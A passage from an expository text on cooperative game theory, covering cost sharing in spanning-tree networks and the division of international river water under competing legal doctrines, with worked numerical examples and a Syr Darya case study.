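In another three-user network, the direct links cost 3, 5 and 6 for users 1, 2 and 3. The links between user 2 and each of the others cost 2, and the link between users 1 and 3 costs 3. The cheapest tree costs 7. The limits are now 2 to 3 for users 1 and 3, and exactly 2 for user 2. Every division from Bird's, (3, 2, 2), to (2, 2, 3) is stable. The nucleolus, (1.33, 2.33, 3.33), is in the core but not stable.

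### When a stable division exists

Let wᵢⱼ be the cost of the link between users i and j, and wᵢ₀ the cost of i's direct link to the source. A spillover stable division exists exactly when the upper limits cover the cost of the cheapest tree:

Σᵢ maxⱼ min{wᵢⱼ, wᵢ₀} ≥ c(N)

where j runs over the users other than i. If the limits add up to less than c(N), someone must pay more than his limit. For the converse, start by charging each user his lower limit, the cost of his cheapest link. These charges never exceed c(N) in total, because Bird's rule collects exactly c(N) by charging each user for one of his own links, which cannot cost less than his cheapest. The charges can then rise, user by user, until they reach c(N), and the condition ensures that this happens before everyone has reached his upper limit.

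The condition for a stable division is hard to meet. Suppose ten villagers each need a pipe that costs 100 to reach the source directly, or 90 to reach any neighbour. The cheapest tree has one direct pipe and nine pipes between neighbours, and costs 910 instead of 1,000. But nobody will pay more than 90, because each villager can free-ride by waiting for the others to build the network and then connecting to a neighbour. The villagers therefore raise at most 900. If a pipe between neighbours costs only 10, the tree costs 190 and they raise at most 100. When all direct links cost the same and all links between users cost the same, a stable division exists only if sharing links saves nothing, and the shortfall grows with the saving.

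### Three users and four

With three users, every spillover stable division is in the core. No user pays more than his direct link would cost, since he could choose that link when joining late. A pair also pays no more than its own network would cost. The third user pays at least his cost of joining the pair, so the pair pays at most c(N) minus that cost. The pair's own network and the third user's link together connect everyone, so c(N) is at most their combined cost.

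The second step fails for a pair among four users, because two users are left over. In an example from Hendrickx and colleagues, users 1 and 2 live near the source and users 3 and 4 live far away. A direct link to the source costs 2 for each near user and 9 for each far user. The link between the near users costs 1, the link between the far users costs 5, and every link between a near user and a far user costs 8. The cheapest tree costs 2 + 1 + 8 + 5 = 16. The limits are 1 to 2 for each near user and 5 to 8 for each far user.

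| Division | Spillover stable | In the core |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | yes | no, because users 1 and 2 pay 4 and could connect for 3 |
| (1, 1, 5, 9) | no, because user 4 pays 9 and could join for 8 | yes |
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | yes | yes |

Neither condition implies the other, so a division that has to withstand both kinds of departure must meet both.

### What a user can expect if he waits

The upper limits assume that a user who leaves expects the worst about who will build. User 2 accepts a charge of 2 under (1, 2, 2) only if he might find nobody but user 3 to link to. If he expects both of the others to connect, he can join for 1. Even if user 3 builds alone, user 1 will want to link to user 3 for 1, and user 2 can then link to user 1 for 1. User 2 therefore never has to pay 2 if he waits. If every user expects all the others to connect, nobody will pay more than 1, and the three will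 raise at most 3 towards a tree that costs 5.

The definition also considers only one deserter at a time. Under (1, 2, 2), users 2 and 3 pay 4 in total, but they would pay only 2 if both waited until user 1 had connected. Atay and Trudeau explain that waiting together is the best case for any group in these networks, because the group's cost depends on whether the outsiders are connected, not on the shape of their network. When there are several sources and users need different ones, the outsiders' choice of source does matter, and a group can sometimes do better by having some members connect first to influence that choice.

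A bigger assumption is that the others always build. Hendrickx and colleagues exclude the possibility that nobody does, and they present their model as a minimal starting point, not a full description of behaviour. Suppose a connection is worth 1.8 to each of the three users. Nobody would build alone, and no pair would build either, since the pair's connections are worth 3.6 and its network costs at least 4. All three together would gain 0.4. Anyone who leaves gets nothing, because the other two won't build, so all three would accept the folk rule's charge of 1.67 each. If a connection is worth 10 instead, the other two will build whatever one user does, so that user gains by waiting. As with the runway, the outcome depends on what the service is worth to each user.

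Finally, the model assumes that latecomers pay only for their own link. Builders who can refuse access can also charge for it, as an airport can with landing fees. Once users 2 and 3 are connected, user 1 saves 2 by linking to one of them instead of the source. Users 2 and 3 can demand nearly all of that saving if they negotiate as a pair, but the fee falls towards zero if they compete to connect user 1.

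### Games in which users decide when to connect

Hendrickx and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2002, but it seems to have had little influence on cooperative models of networks. In their 2020 review, Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga list five cooperative games for spanning tree problems, but not the spillover game. Atay and Trudeau do not cite the paper. Most work on strategic users instead models their moves directly.

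Bergantiños and Lorenzo (2004), in *A non-cooperative approach to the cost spanning tree problem*, studied a connection game inspired by a real case in which villagers had to pay for their own water pipes. They found that the game's equilibria, in which no user can gain by changing only his own strategy, are closely related to situations in which users connect to the source one after another.

If the three users connect in this way, with user 1 first, and each pays for his own link, they pay Bird's allocation of (3, 1, 1). User 1 would rather wait to avoid this, but if everyone waits, whoever connects first ends up in his position. If that is user 2, the network costs 6 instead of 5. According to *Realizing efficient outcomes in cost spanning problems* (Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga, 2004), the users in the real case did connect inefficiently.

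*Opportune moment strategies for a cost spanning tree game* (Fernández, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2009) presents strategies that lead self-interested users to build a cheapest tree, even when they can wait for others to build. No group of users can gain by abandoning these strategies together.

Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga designed a procedure that makes waiting costly. Every user announces how much he would pay each of the others to go first. The user with the highest net offer (offers received minus offers made) becomes the proposer and collects what the others offered him. He then proposes a network that connects at least himself, and a way to share its cost. If everyone agrees, they build it, and any users still unconnected repeat the procedure. If anyone refuses, the proposer must build his own direct link, and the others continue without him but can link to him.

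In the three-user network, suppose each user offers 2/3 to each of the others. If user 1 becomes the proposer, he collects 4/3 and pays 3 for his link, so he pays 5/3 in total. The others each pay him 2/3 and pay 1 for their own links, which is also 5/3. If user 2 becomes the proposer, he proposes the cheapest tree instead of building his direct link, which costs 4. He asks the others for 1 each, which is what they would pay to link up after a refusal. He pays the remaining 3, minus the 4/3 he has collected, which is again 5/3.

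A user who tries to free-ride by offering nothing raises his net offer, becomes the proposer and still pays 5/3. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga proved that the procedure always leads to the folk rule's division when users look ahead and act in their own interest at every stage. *A non-cooperative approach to the folk rule* (Hernández, Peris and Vidal Puga, 2023) obtains the same division from a different sequential game, based on the optimistic assumption that outsiders are already connected.

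User 1 would still prefer to ignore the procedure and join later at a cost of 1. The procedure works only if something, such as a village council, can hold users to their offers and make the proposer connect. This is why strategic behaviour can lead to the folk rule here even though the rule fails spillover stability.

The procedure also has a version for users who may be unwilling or unable to pay. Suppose user 1's direct link costs 8, user 2's costs 12 and the link between them costs 4. A connection is worth 5 to user 1 and 100 to user 2, but the folk rule charges each of them 6. In this version, a user who becomes the proposer may declare himself insolvent. From then on, he makes no offers but can still receive them, and he votes on proposals that affect him.

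To find a fair division for such cases, Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga assume that outsiders connect only if this is worthwhile. User 1 can count on user 2 to connect, so he can join for 4 and gain 1. User 2 can count on user 1 to contribute at most 5 of the total cost of 12, so she gains 100 − 7 = 93. Together they also gain 105 − 12 = 93. The Shapley value gives 0.5 of this to user 1 and 92.5 to user 2, so user 1 pays 4.5 and user 2 pays 7.5. Bergantiños and Lorenzo (2008) extended their own connection game to users with limited budgets in *Noncooperative cost spanning tree games with budget restrictions*.

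These models assume that everyone knows the cost of each link. When users have private information about costs and control who may connect through them, they can mislead the others as well as wait for them to build. *Cost Sharing under Private Costs and Connection Control on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2023) shows that mechanisms based on the Shapley value and on Bird's rule cannot guarantee truthful reports in that case.

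## Sharing river water when every country always wants more

Countries on a river lose when others use the water first, unlike users of a network, who gain when others connect before them. Creditors in a bank run face a similar negative externality, but a euro is worth the same to each of them, while a unit of water can be worth much more to one country than to another. Countries can therefore increase the total benefit they share by letting water flow to where it is most useful, and those that receive it can pay for it.

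Ambec and Sprumont (2002), in *Sharing a River*, turned this into a cooperative game. Countries 1 to n lie along a river, numbered from the source to the mouth. A volume eᵢ of water enters the river in country i, which gains a benefit bᵢ(xᵢ), measured in money, from consuming xᵢ. More water always brings more benefit, but each unit adds less than the one before. A country's payoff is its benefit plus the money it receives from other countries, minus the money it pays them. Since water cannot flow upstream, the first j countries can consume no more than has entered the river by then:

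x₁ + … + xⱼ ≤ e₁ + … + eⱼ for every j

Suppose three countries have inflows of 5, 4 and 0 and benefits of √x₁, 2√x₂ and 2√x₃. If each consumes the water that enters its own territory, their benefits are 2.24, 4 and 0, or 6.24 in total. The total is largest when one more unit would add the same benefit in every country. Here that means countries 2 and 3 each consume four times as much as country 1, so the best division of the 9 units is (1, 4, 4), with a total benefit of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Country 1 lets 4 of its 5 units flow on, and country 2 passes on 4 of the 8 it then has.

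Sometimes the countries cannot equalise the benefit of one more unit of water. If only a quarter of a unit entered in country 1, country 1 would consume all of it and still value additional water more than its neighbours do, but they could not send any back upstream.

### Two legal doctrines and three games

Country 1's benefit falls from 2.24 to 1 under the best plan. How much the others owe Country 1 depends on who owns the water, and lawyers have proposed two opposite answers about who does.

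Under absolute territorial sovereignty, a country may do as it likes with the water that enters the river on its territory. This principle is also called the Harmon doctrine, after Judson Harmon, the US attorney general who asserted it against Mexico in 1895. Under unlimited territorial integrity, a country is entitled to the river's natural flow, so upstream countries may not reduce it. This is the extreme form of the territorial integration of all basin states, a principle under which the water belongs to all the countries together, wherever it enters.

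Neither doctrine is settled law. Meshel (2022), in *The Harmon Doctrine*, challenges the prevailing view that territorial sovereignty is defunct. Van den Brink, van der Laan and Moes (2010), in *Fair Agreements for Sharing International Rivers with Multiple Springs and Externalities*, note that the Helsinki Rules of 1966 and the UN watercourses convention of 1997 recognise neither an upstream country's claim to water caught on its territory nor a downstream country's claim based on historical use. The doctrines are thus better understood as opening positions in a negotiation.

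Each doctrine gives a value to every coalition. In the first game, based on territorial integrity, a coalition can use all the water that would reach it if the outsiders consumed nothing. For example, countries 2 and 3 could share all 9 units and gain 8.49.

Under sovereignty, a coalition controls only the water that enters the river in its members' territories. Members can pass water to each other only if no outsider lies between them, because an outsider would take it. Countries 1 and 3 therefore gain nothing by cooperating without country 2. This assumes that country 2 always wants more water. Ambec and Ehlers (2008) dropped that assumption in *Sharing a river among satiable agents*.

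In the last game, the outsiders have already consumed all the water they could reach. A member with an outsider anywhere downstream gets nothing, so a coalition without the country furthest downstream has a value of 0. Countries 2 and 3 can still share the 4 units that enter below country 1.

| Coalition | Last game | Sovereignty | First game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
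| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| 2 and 3 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 8.49 |
| All three | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The values never decrease from left to right, and Atay and Trudeau show that this ranking holds for every river. The last game is so pessimistic because it lets country 3 claim water before the water has passed through countries 1 and 2. Geography makes that implausible unless the law or a stronger neighbour forces the upstream countries to let the water through.

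The first and last games are not dual. If country 1 chooses first, it consumes all 5 of its units, and countries 2 and 3 share the other 4. The total is 2.24 + 5.66 = 7.89 instead of 9. As in a network, the order of choice affects the total, so the upper bounds from one game and the lower bounds from the other allow different divisions.

### The downstream incremental division

Ambec and Sprumont required a division to meet the bounds set by both doctrines. Every coalition should receive at least its sovereignty value, since it could otherwise do better alone. No coalition should receive more than its first-game value, which is what it could achieve if the other countries did not exist. They argued that because the water is scarce, no group should profit from the others' presence.

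Only one division meets both requirements. Consider the first j countries along the river. All the outsiders lie downstream, so they neither supply these countries with water nor take any from them. The value of this group is therefore the same under both doctrines, and the group must receive exactly that amount. In the example, country 1 must receive 2.24, countries 1 and 2 together 6.71, and all three 9. Country 2 then receives 4.47 and country 3 receives 2.29. In general, country i receives

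dᵢ = v({1, …, i}) − v({1, …, i − 1})

This shows that no other division can meet both requirements. This one does meet both. Each dᵢ is country i's marginal contribution when the countries arrive in order from the source to the mouth. Ambec and Sprumont proved that the sovereignty game is convex, so the marginal contributions in any order give a division in its core. The first game gives the same marginal contributions in source-to-mouth order, and it is concave because countries that draw on the same water add less to a larger group, so the division is also in its anti-core. In the example, countries 2 and 3 receive 6.76, between their bounds of 5.66 and 8.49, and countries 1 and 3 receive 4.53, between 2.24 and 6.71.

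This is the downstream incremental division. To carry it out, country 3 pays 1.71 to country 2, which keeps 0.47 and passes 1.24 to country 1. The 1.24 is exactly what country 1 loses by releasing 4 units.

The same division follows from conditions that don't refer to a game. In *Independence Axioms for Water Allocation*, van den Brink, Estévez-Fernández and colleagues (2011) require that the countries use the water efficiently and waste no money, that no country ends up worse off than with no water, and that no country receives more than it would gain from consuming all the water in the river. A country's payoff also must not depend on how much the countries downstream benefit from water. If countries 2 and 3 had no use for water, they would receive 0 and country 1 would receive 2.24, so country 1 must also receive 2.24 when they do want water. If only country 3 had no use for water, countries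 1 and 2 would have 6.71 between them, which leaves 4.47 for country 2. Country 3 then receives the remaining 2.29.

As with runways, the outcome depends on which independence condition is used. If a country's payoff must instead be independent of upstream countries' benefits, the result is (0.51, 2.49, 6). Country 3 in effect owns the whole river, and the others pay it for the water they consume. This division meets the first-game bounds but not the sovereignty bounds.

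### Making no payments

The countries could also follow the best plan without any payments, which gives (1, 4, 4). No coalition receives more than its first-game value, because a coalition that chooses first could choose its part of the best plan. This division also meets the last-game bounds, since countries 2 and 3 together receive 8, more than the required 5.66.

The rule does break the sovereignty bounds. Country 1 receives 1 but could gain 2.24 by consuming its own water, and countries 1 and 2 together receive 5 but could gain 6.71 from theirs. Atay and Trudeau recommend the rule when nobody can work out what each coalition would achieve alone, because it doesn't require that information. But it is stable only if country 1 has no right to keep its water. If country 1 has that right, or has dams that let it keep the water anyway, it would give up more than half its benefit under the rule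 and get nothing in return.

### Who should gain from cooperation?

The downstream incremental division has a similar weakness. If country 1 keeps its 5 units, it gains 2.24 and the others gain 5.66. Cooperation adds 1.11 to the total, all of which goes to countries 2 and 3. Country 1 never gains from letting water through, however much the others need it, so it has no positive reason to agree. The upper bound causes this, because the most that the country furthest upstream could get by choosing first is the benefit of consuming all its own water.

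Van den Brink and colleagues report an argument for the opposite extreme. Country 1 could threaten to keep its water unless the others hand over almost the entire gain, and country 2 could do the same to country 3. Each country then receives its marginal contribution when the countries join in order from the mouth to the source. This is called the upstream incremental division, and here it is (3.34, 5.66, 0). Country 3 receives 0 because it pays 4 for water that is worth 4 to it.

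The ultimatum works only if country 1 can commit itself to refusing offers it would gain from accepting. Once the others offer slightly more than 1.24 for the 4 units, country 1 is better off accepting. The others control the money, so they could equally commit themselves to paying no more than that. Country 1 loses 1.24 by giving up the 4 units and the others gain 2.34, so any payment between these amounts leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without a deal.

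Between the extremes, van den Brink and colleagues propose a family of divisions in which each country has a weight. At every border, the countries upstream and the countries downstream split the gain from cooperating in proportion to their total weights. Giving all the weight to country 3 produces the downstream incremental division, and giving it all to country 1 produces the upstream incremental one. With equal weights, country 1 receives a third of the gain of 1.11 at its border, and country 3 receives a third of the gain of 2.29 at its border, so the division is (2.61, 5.63, 0.76).

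Every division in this family is in the core of the sovereignty game. The equal-weights version also works on a river with several springs, where no single country lies furthest upstream and the upstream incremental division has no obvious counterpart. But its results depend on borders. If country 3 split in two, the downstream side would gain weight even if the same people used the same water.

| Division | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Meets all first-game bounds | Meets all sovereignty bounds |
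|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 1 | 4 | 4 | yes | no |
| Country 3 owns the river | 0.51 | 2.49 | 6 | yes | no |
| Downstream incremental | 2.24 | 4.47 | 2.29 | yes | yes |
| Equal weights | 2.61 | 5.63 | 0.76 | no | yes |
| Shapley value of the sovereignty game | 2.68 | 5.28 | 1.04 | no | yes |
| Upstream incremental | 3.34 | 5.66 | 0 | no | yes |

Atay and Trudeau reply to the criticism that stability does not require the upper bounds. Every division that meets the first-game bounds also meets the last-game bounds, but some divisions meet only the last-game bounds, and some of these give upstream countries more. In the example, the last game requires only that no country receive less than 0 and that countries 2 and 3 together receive at least 5.66. Country 1 can then receive up to 3.34, which is what the upstream incremental division gives it.

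This removes the upper limit on country 1's payoff but doesn't guarantee it anything, since (0, 0, 9) also meets the last-game bounds. Anyone who thinks upstream countries deserve compensation still needs the sovereignty bounds or something like them. Atay and Trudeau describe the sovereignty game as a compromise between the optimistic and pessimistic games.

### Assigning rights before trading

Another approach is to decide who owns the water and let the countries trade. In *Trading water along a river*, Wang (2011) allowed each country to sell water only to its immediate downstream neighbour and showed that this trade leads to the efficient plan and to a division in the core.

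In the example, one more unit is worth 0.5 to every country under the best plan, so 0.5 is the market price. If each country owns the water that enters on its territory, country 1 sells 4 units to country 2 for a total of 2, and country 2 sells 4 units to country 3 for the same amount. The payoffs are (3, 4, 2), which meet all the sovereignty bounds. This assumes that no country tries to influence the price, which is a strong assumption with one seller at each border and only a few buyers.

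The recent literature concentrates on the initial rights. *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (2026) assigns rights using only objective information about the countries, such as inflows, and leaves trade for later. This avoids a practical problem with the river games, which require everyone to know what water is worth to every country, even though countries have good reason to exaggerate its value to them.

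In *Fair allocation of riparian water rights*, Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2024) use ethical conditions to derive several rules for assigning water rights, and apply them to the Nile. One rule is connected to the Shapley value, and others are compromises between the two doctrines.

The Shapley value fits this approach well. Let the value of a coalition be the amount of water it could take by choosing first, which is everything that enters the river at or above its most downstream member. This is 5 for country 1 alone and 9 for any coalition that includes country 2 or 3. The result is a runway game, and its Shapley value divides the 5 units that enter at country 1 equally among all three countries and the 4 units that enter at country 2 equally between countries 2 and 3. The rights are then 1.67, 3.67 and 3.67 units. Country 1 sells 0.67 units at a price of 0.5, and the payoffs are (1.33,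 3.83, 3.83). The countries still consume (1, 4, 4), so the choice of rights affects only the payments between them.

*Social choice with transfers* (2025) applies the Shapley value to the benefits of three countries with equal rights to a river. The efficient division of 100 units of water is about (7.1, 28.6, 64.3), and country 3 pays 1.8 to country 1 and 1.0 to country 2. These figures match the Shapley value of the first game when the benefits are √x, 2√x and 3√x and every country can reach all the water. Under equal rights, the heaviest user therefore compensates the others, wherever they are on the river.

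### Agreements that survive a drought

In the models so far, inflows are certain. Ambec, Dinar and McKinney (2013), in *Water sharing agreements sustainable to reduced flows*, studied agreements that countries sign before they know how much water will come. No authority can force a sovereign country to comply, so an agreement holds in a drought only if each country still prefers releasing water for payment to keeping it. Between 1950 and 2005, states sharing international rivers made 112 complaints about droughts and floods, of which 106 concerned droughts. During the drought of 1998–2000, Israel said that it could not deliver the water it had promised Jordan in their 1994 treaty.

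Suppose the countries in the example agree on the plan for normal years, and droughts are too rare to affect the terms. Country 1 must release 4 units whatever its inflow. The less water it has, the more it loses by releasing them.

| Inflow in country 1 | Loss from releasing 4 units |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 4.5 | 1.41 |
| 4.2 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2 |

Under the downstream incremental division, country 1 receives 1.24 for its water, so it breaks the agreement if its inflow falls below 5. With equal weights, it receives 1.61 and complies down to an inflow of about 4.2. Under the upstream incremental division, it receives 2.34 and complies as long as it has 4 units to release.

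Ambec and colleagues proved that this ranking holds in general. Of all the divisions in the core of the sovereignty game, the upstream incremental one withstands the most severe droughts, and the downstream incremental one withstands the least. A country loses more by breaking its promise when its payment is higher. The upstream incremental payments are the highest possible, because the downstream countries would refuse to pay more and would share their own water instead. This is a practical reason to favour upstream countries that does not depend on ultimatums or on who deserves what.

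The same ranking holds when countries promise a share of the flow instead of a fixed amount, as long as the payments stay fixed. If both the releases and the payments depend on the flow, the countries can always design an agreement that no country wants to break. For instance, when country 1's inflow falls to 4, the best plan requires it to release only 3.11 units, and a payment of 1.06 covers its loss. The 1996 Ganges treaty between India and Bangladesh also adjusts the division of water to the flow. The countries share low flows equally, Bangladesh receives a fixed amount of intermediate flows, and India receives a fixed amount of high flows.

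### The Syr Darya

Ambec and colleagues applied their analysis to the Syr Darya, one of the main rivers of the Aral Sea basin. About 74% of its water originates in Kyrgyzstan, 17% in Uzbekistan and 7% in Kazakhstan. Kyrgyzstan wants to release water from its Toktogul reservoir in winter, when it needs electricity, but the two downstream countries need the water in summer to irrigate wheat and cotton.

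In the Bishkek agreement of 1998, Kyrgyzstan promised to release 3.25 billion cubic metres of water each summer and to supply 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. In return, it was to receive coal worth 22 million dollars from Kazakhstan and electricity and gas worth 48.5 million dollars from Uzbekistan. The three countries later changed the summer release to 1.3 billion cubic metres for 2000 and 2.5 billion for 2001.

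Ambec and colleagues used a model of the basin's water, farming and economy to estimate each country's benefit from the water. They calculated the lowest and highest payments to Kyrgyzstan that are in the core. The lowest is the downstream incremental payment, and the highest is the upstream incremental payment.

| Agreement | Summer release (billion m³) | Lowest payment (million dollars) | Highest payment (million dollars) |
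|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.25 | 33.3 | 1,633 |
| 2000 | 1.3 | 13.2 | 682 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 25.5 | 1,277 |

The range is so wide because the water is worth about 50 times as much in the fields as in the turbines. The 70.5 million dollars agreed in 1998 is near the bottom of the range and gave Kyrgyzstan about 2% of the estimated gain from cooperation. The top of the range assumes that none of the released water would have reached the fields in summer without the agreement, so it probably overstates what the downstream countries would have been willing to pay.

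The lowest payment equals Kyrgyzstan's average loss of hydropower, so it is too small in any year with less water than average. Ambec and colleagues put the threshold at an inflow of about 11 billion cubic metres and say that inflows are lower 40% of the time. Their own estimates of the losses imply a threshold of about 12 billion, and inflows were below that about 60% of the time.

Either the highest payment or the 70.5 million dollars would have kept Kyrgyzstan in the agreement at any inflow of the past 100 years. Even at the lowest inflow considered, 6.5 billion cubic metres, the release would have cost Kyrgyzstan only 34.4 million dollars. However, the 70.5 million also paid for electricity from Kyrgyzstan, so the margin for the water alone was smaller than these figures suggest.

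## Sharing river water when countries can have enough

The model so far assumes that every country always benefits from more water. Ambec and Ehlers (2006), in *Sharing a River among Satiable Countries*, an earlier version of their 2008 article, call this assumption unnatural because too much water can cause floods and raise the costs of sanitation. They instead give each country a satiation point, the amount of water at which its benefit is largest. A country never consumes more than that and lets the rest flow downstream.

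In the sovereignty game, country 2 therefore no longer takes everything that country 1 releases. Some of the water may reach country 3, so countries 1 and 3 may gain by cooperating without country 2. Country 2 also benefits from their deal, because without it no water would have reached country 2. What country 2 can secure alone now depends on whether countries 1 and 3 cooperate, so a single value for each coalition no longer describes the game.

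### Sending water past a country

Suppose 4 units of water enter the river in country 1 and none in countries 2 and 3. The benefits are

b₁ = 4x₁ − x₁²/2, b₂ = 2x₂ − x₂²/2, b₃ = 10x₃ − x₃²/2

The satiation points are 4, 2 and 10 units. Ambec and Ehlers also assume that a country's first drops of water are extremely valuable, so every country consumes some water under the best plan. These functions do not satisfy that assumption, which keeps the numbers simple.

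Country 1 alone consumes all 4 units and gains 8. The best plan for all three countries sends all the water to country 3, which gains 32. This is best because even the last unit adds more than 6 there, while a unit adds at most 4 in country 1 and at most 2 in country 2.

If country 2 stays out of the agreement, it takes the first 2 units that arrive.

| Released by country 1 | Taken by country 2 | Reaches country 3 | Benefit of country 1 | Benefit of country 3 | Countries 1 and 3 together |
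|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

A small release makes countries 1 and 3 worse off, but releasing all 4 units raises their joint benefit from 8 to 18. Country 2 gains 2 without paying anything.

A country can be worse off if it needs more water. If country 2 could use 3.5 units, only half a unit would reach country 3, where it would be worth about 4.9. Countries 1 and 3 would do better together if country 1 kept its water and gained 8, and country 2 would get nothing.

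### Working backwards from the mouth

To find the value of a coalition, Ambec and Ehlers fix a grouping of all the countries and treat each group as one player in a game where decisions proceed downstream. They solve this game by backward induction, working back from the last decision to the first.

1. Split each group into stretches of neighbouring countries, and list all the stretches from the source to the mouth.
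2. Take the last stretch. For every amount of water that might reach it, find the consumption that gives its members the largest total benefit.
3. Move one stretch upstream. For every amount that might arrive, choose how much its members consume and how much they release. The best choice maximises the benefit of the whole group, including members further downstream, given what the stretches below will take.
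4. Repeat this until the first stretch, which has only its own inflow.
5. Follow the choices down the river with the actual inflows. The value of each group is the sum of its members' benefits.

When countries 1 and 3 form a group and country 2 is alone, country 3 consumes whatever arrives, up to 10 units. Country 2 also consumes whatever arrives, up to 2 units, because it has no partner downstream to save water for. Country 1 knows this, so it faces the choices in the table, and the last is the best. The group's value is 18 and country 2's is 2.

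Ambec and Ehlers assume that a group releases water when it is indifferent between releasing and keeping it. They also assume that no country's inflow exceeds its satiation point. This loses no generality, because a country with more water than it can use passes on the surplus anyway, and the surplus can be counted as part of its downstream neighbour's inflow.

The order of moves matters because it rules out empty threats. For example, country 2 could threaten to take all the water that arrives, and if the others believed this, country 1 would never release any. But taking all 4 units would reduce country 2's benefit from 2 to 0, so it would not carry out the threat once the water had arrived.

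### Two expectations about the outsiders

The same procedure gives the whole partition function.

| Coalition | Value if the outsiders act separately | Value if the outsiders cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 32 | 32 |

The columns differ only for country 2. Each pair has the same value in both columns because the one country outside it has no one to cooperate with. Country 1 can keep its water whatever the others do, and country 3 gets nothing from countries 1 and 2, which can use all 4 units themselves.

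Each column gives its own core. The non-cooperative core contains the divisions that give every coalition at least its value when the outsiders all act separately, and the cooperative core uses the values when they all act together. In the example, both cores require at least 8 for country 1 and at least 18 for countries 1 and 3 together. The cooperative core also requires at least 2 for country 2, while the non-cooperative core requires only that countries 1 and 2 together receive at least 9.

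Ambec and Ehlers proved that a coalition's value is never lower than when the countries outside it all act separately. An outsider acting alone takes all the water it can use, while one with a partner downstream may let some through. A country considering leaving an agreement is therefore being pessimistic if it expects the others to split up, and the cooperative core is always contained in the non-cooperative core.

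The downstream incremental division, which gives each country what it adds by joining the countries upstream, is (8, 1, 23). It is in the non-cooperative core but not in the cooperative core, because country 2 receives only 1 when it could leave and take 2 units of the water that country 1 would still send to country 3.

### What survives satiation

The first of three main results in the journal version of Ambec and Ehlers is that the downstream incremental division is still the only one that lies in the non-cooperative core and gives no coalition more than its first-game value. The earlier theorem for countries that always want more is a special case of this result.

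The new difficulty in the proof is coalitions with gaps, such as countries 1 and 3. When these two send water past country 2 and it takes all it wants, they get a benefit of 18 and country 2 gets 2, for a total of 20. The best plan for all three must be worth at least this much, and here it is worth 32. The downstream incremental division gives country 2 only what it adds to country 1's total, which is never more than 2, its largest possible benefit. Countries 1 and 3 therefore receive at least the 18 they could get on their own.

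This compromise between the two legal doctrines is no longer possible if countries expect the others to keep cooperating. Countries 1 and 2 could then demand 8 and 2, a total of 10, but their combined value in the first game is only 9.

The second result is that the cooperative core may also be empty, but only with at least four countries. With three, Ambec and Ehlers show that one of two divisions always works. If country 2's cooperative value is no more than it receives under the downstream incremental division, that division is in the cooperative core. Otherwise, countries 1 and 2 can receive their own cooperative values and country 3 the rest, which gives (8, 2, 22) in the example. Country 3 then gets at least its own cooperative value, because countries 1 and 3 can always secure at least as much together as separately, and admitting country 2 adds at least its value to theirs.

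The third result concerns coalitions of neighbouring countries, which Ambec and Ehlers expect to cooperate more easily than distant ones. The downstream incremental division gives every such coalition at least its value, however the outsiders are grouped, if and only if no single country's value depends on how the others are grouped. Here country 2's value does depend on this, so the division gives some coalition of neighbours less than its value under some grouping.

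However, excluding coalitions with gaps would undermine the model, since satiation matters only because countries such as 1 and 3 can make a deal across country 2. If such deals are too difficult to arrange, country 2 has no reason to expect any water after it leaves, and the downstream incremental division is safe.

### Four countries and an empty core

Ambec and Ehlers use an example with four countries whose benefits, over the relevant range, are

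b₁ = 50x₁ − x₁²/2, b₂ = 100x₂ − 10x₂², b₃ = 100x₃ − 10x₃², b₄ = 100x₄ − x₄²

In the working paper's example, countries 1 and 4 can use 50 units of water each, countries 2 and 3 can use only 5 each, and the inflows are 33, 4, 4 and 37. The paper gives country 4's benefit from 39 units as 2,400, but the correct figure is 2,379. With that figure, countries 1, 3 and 4 would not send water past country 2. The example works with the same benefit functions if the inflows are 43, 4, 4 and 42.

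| Country | Inflow | Consumption under the best plan | Value if the others cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 39.4 | 1,225.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 250 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 250 |
| 4 | 42 | 44.7 | 2,436 |
| Total | 93 | 93 | 4,161.5 |

The best plan produces a total benefit of 4,159.7, which is 1.8 less than the sum of what the four countries can individually demand. If country 2 leaves, the other three still gain by sending water from country 1 to country 4, and country 2 takes the one extra unit it needs. Country 3 can do the same if it leaves. Countries 2 and 3 would therefore each rather stay out of the agreement while the others maintain it.

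But the two expectations cannot both come true. If countries 2 and 3 both leave, the water from country 1 loses 2 units in total as it passes them. Countries 1 and 4 would then gain more by each using its own inflow (3,661.5) than by cooperating (3,653.7), so they would stop cooperating, and countries 2 and 3 would get 240 each instead of 250. When the cooperative core is empty, no agreement can survive if each country believes that it alone would leave, but that belief may be wrong.

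With more than three countries, a coalition may also gain less when all the outsiders cooperate than when only some do. Ambec and Ehlers show this with inflows of 33, 4, 5 and 35. If countries 1 and 4 cooperate and country 3 acts alone, country 1 sends water downstream, and country 2 takes 1 unit and gains 250. If country 3 joins them, it can supply country 4 with some of its own water, so sending water past country 2 is no longer worth the loss, and country 2 gains only 240.

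Country 2 therefore has the same value whether the outsiders all act separately or all cooperate, and the same is true of every other country. Yet the downstream incremental division gives countries 2 and 3 about 490 together, although they could secure 500 while countries 1 and 4 cooperate. This is why the third result requires a country's value to be the same under every grouping of the outsiders, not just these two.

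### The same dispute over climate agreements

Economists who study climate treaties disagree about the same assumption. Ambec and Ehlers contrast two papers. Chander and Tulkens (1997) assumed that an agreement collapses when some members leave and found that a global agreement can be stable. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) assumed that the remaining countries keep cooperating and concluded that at least one country would always leave.

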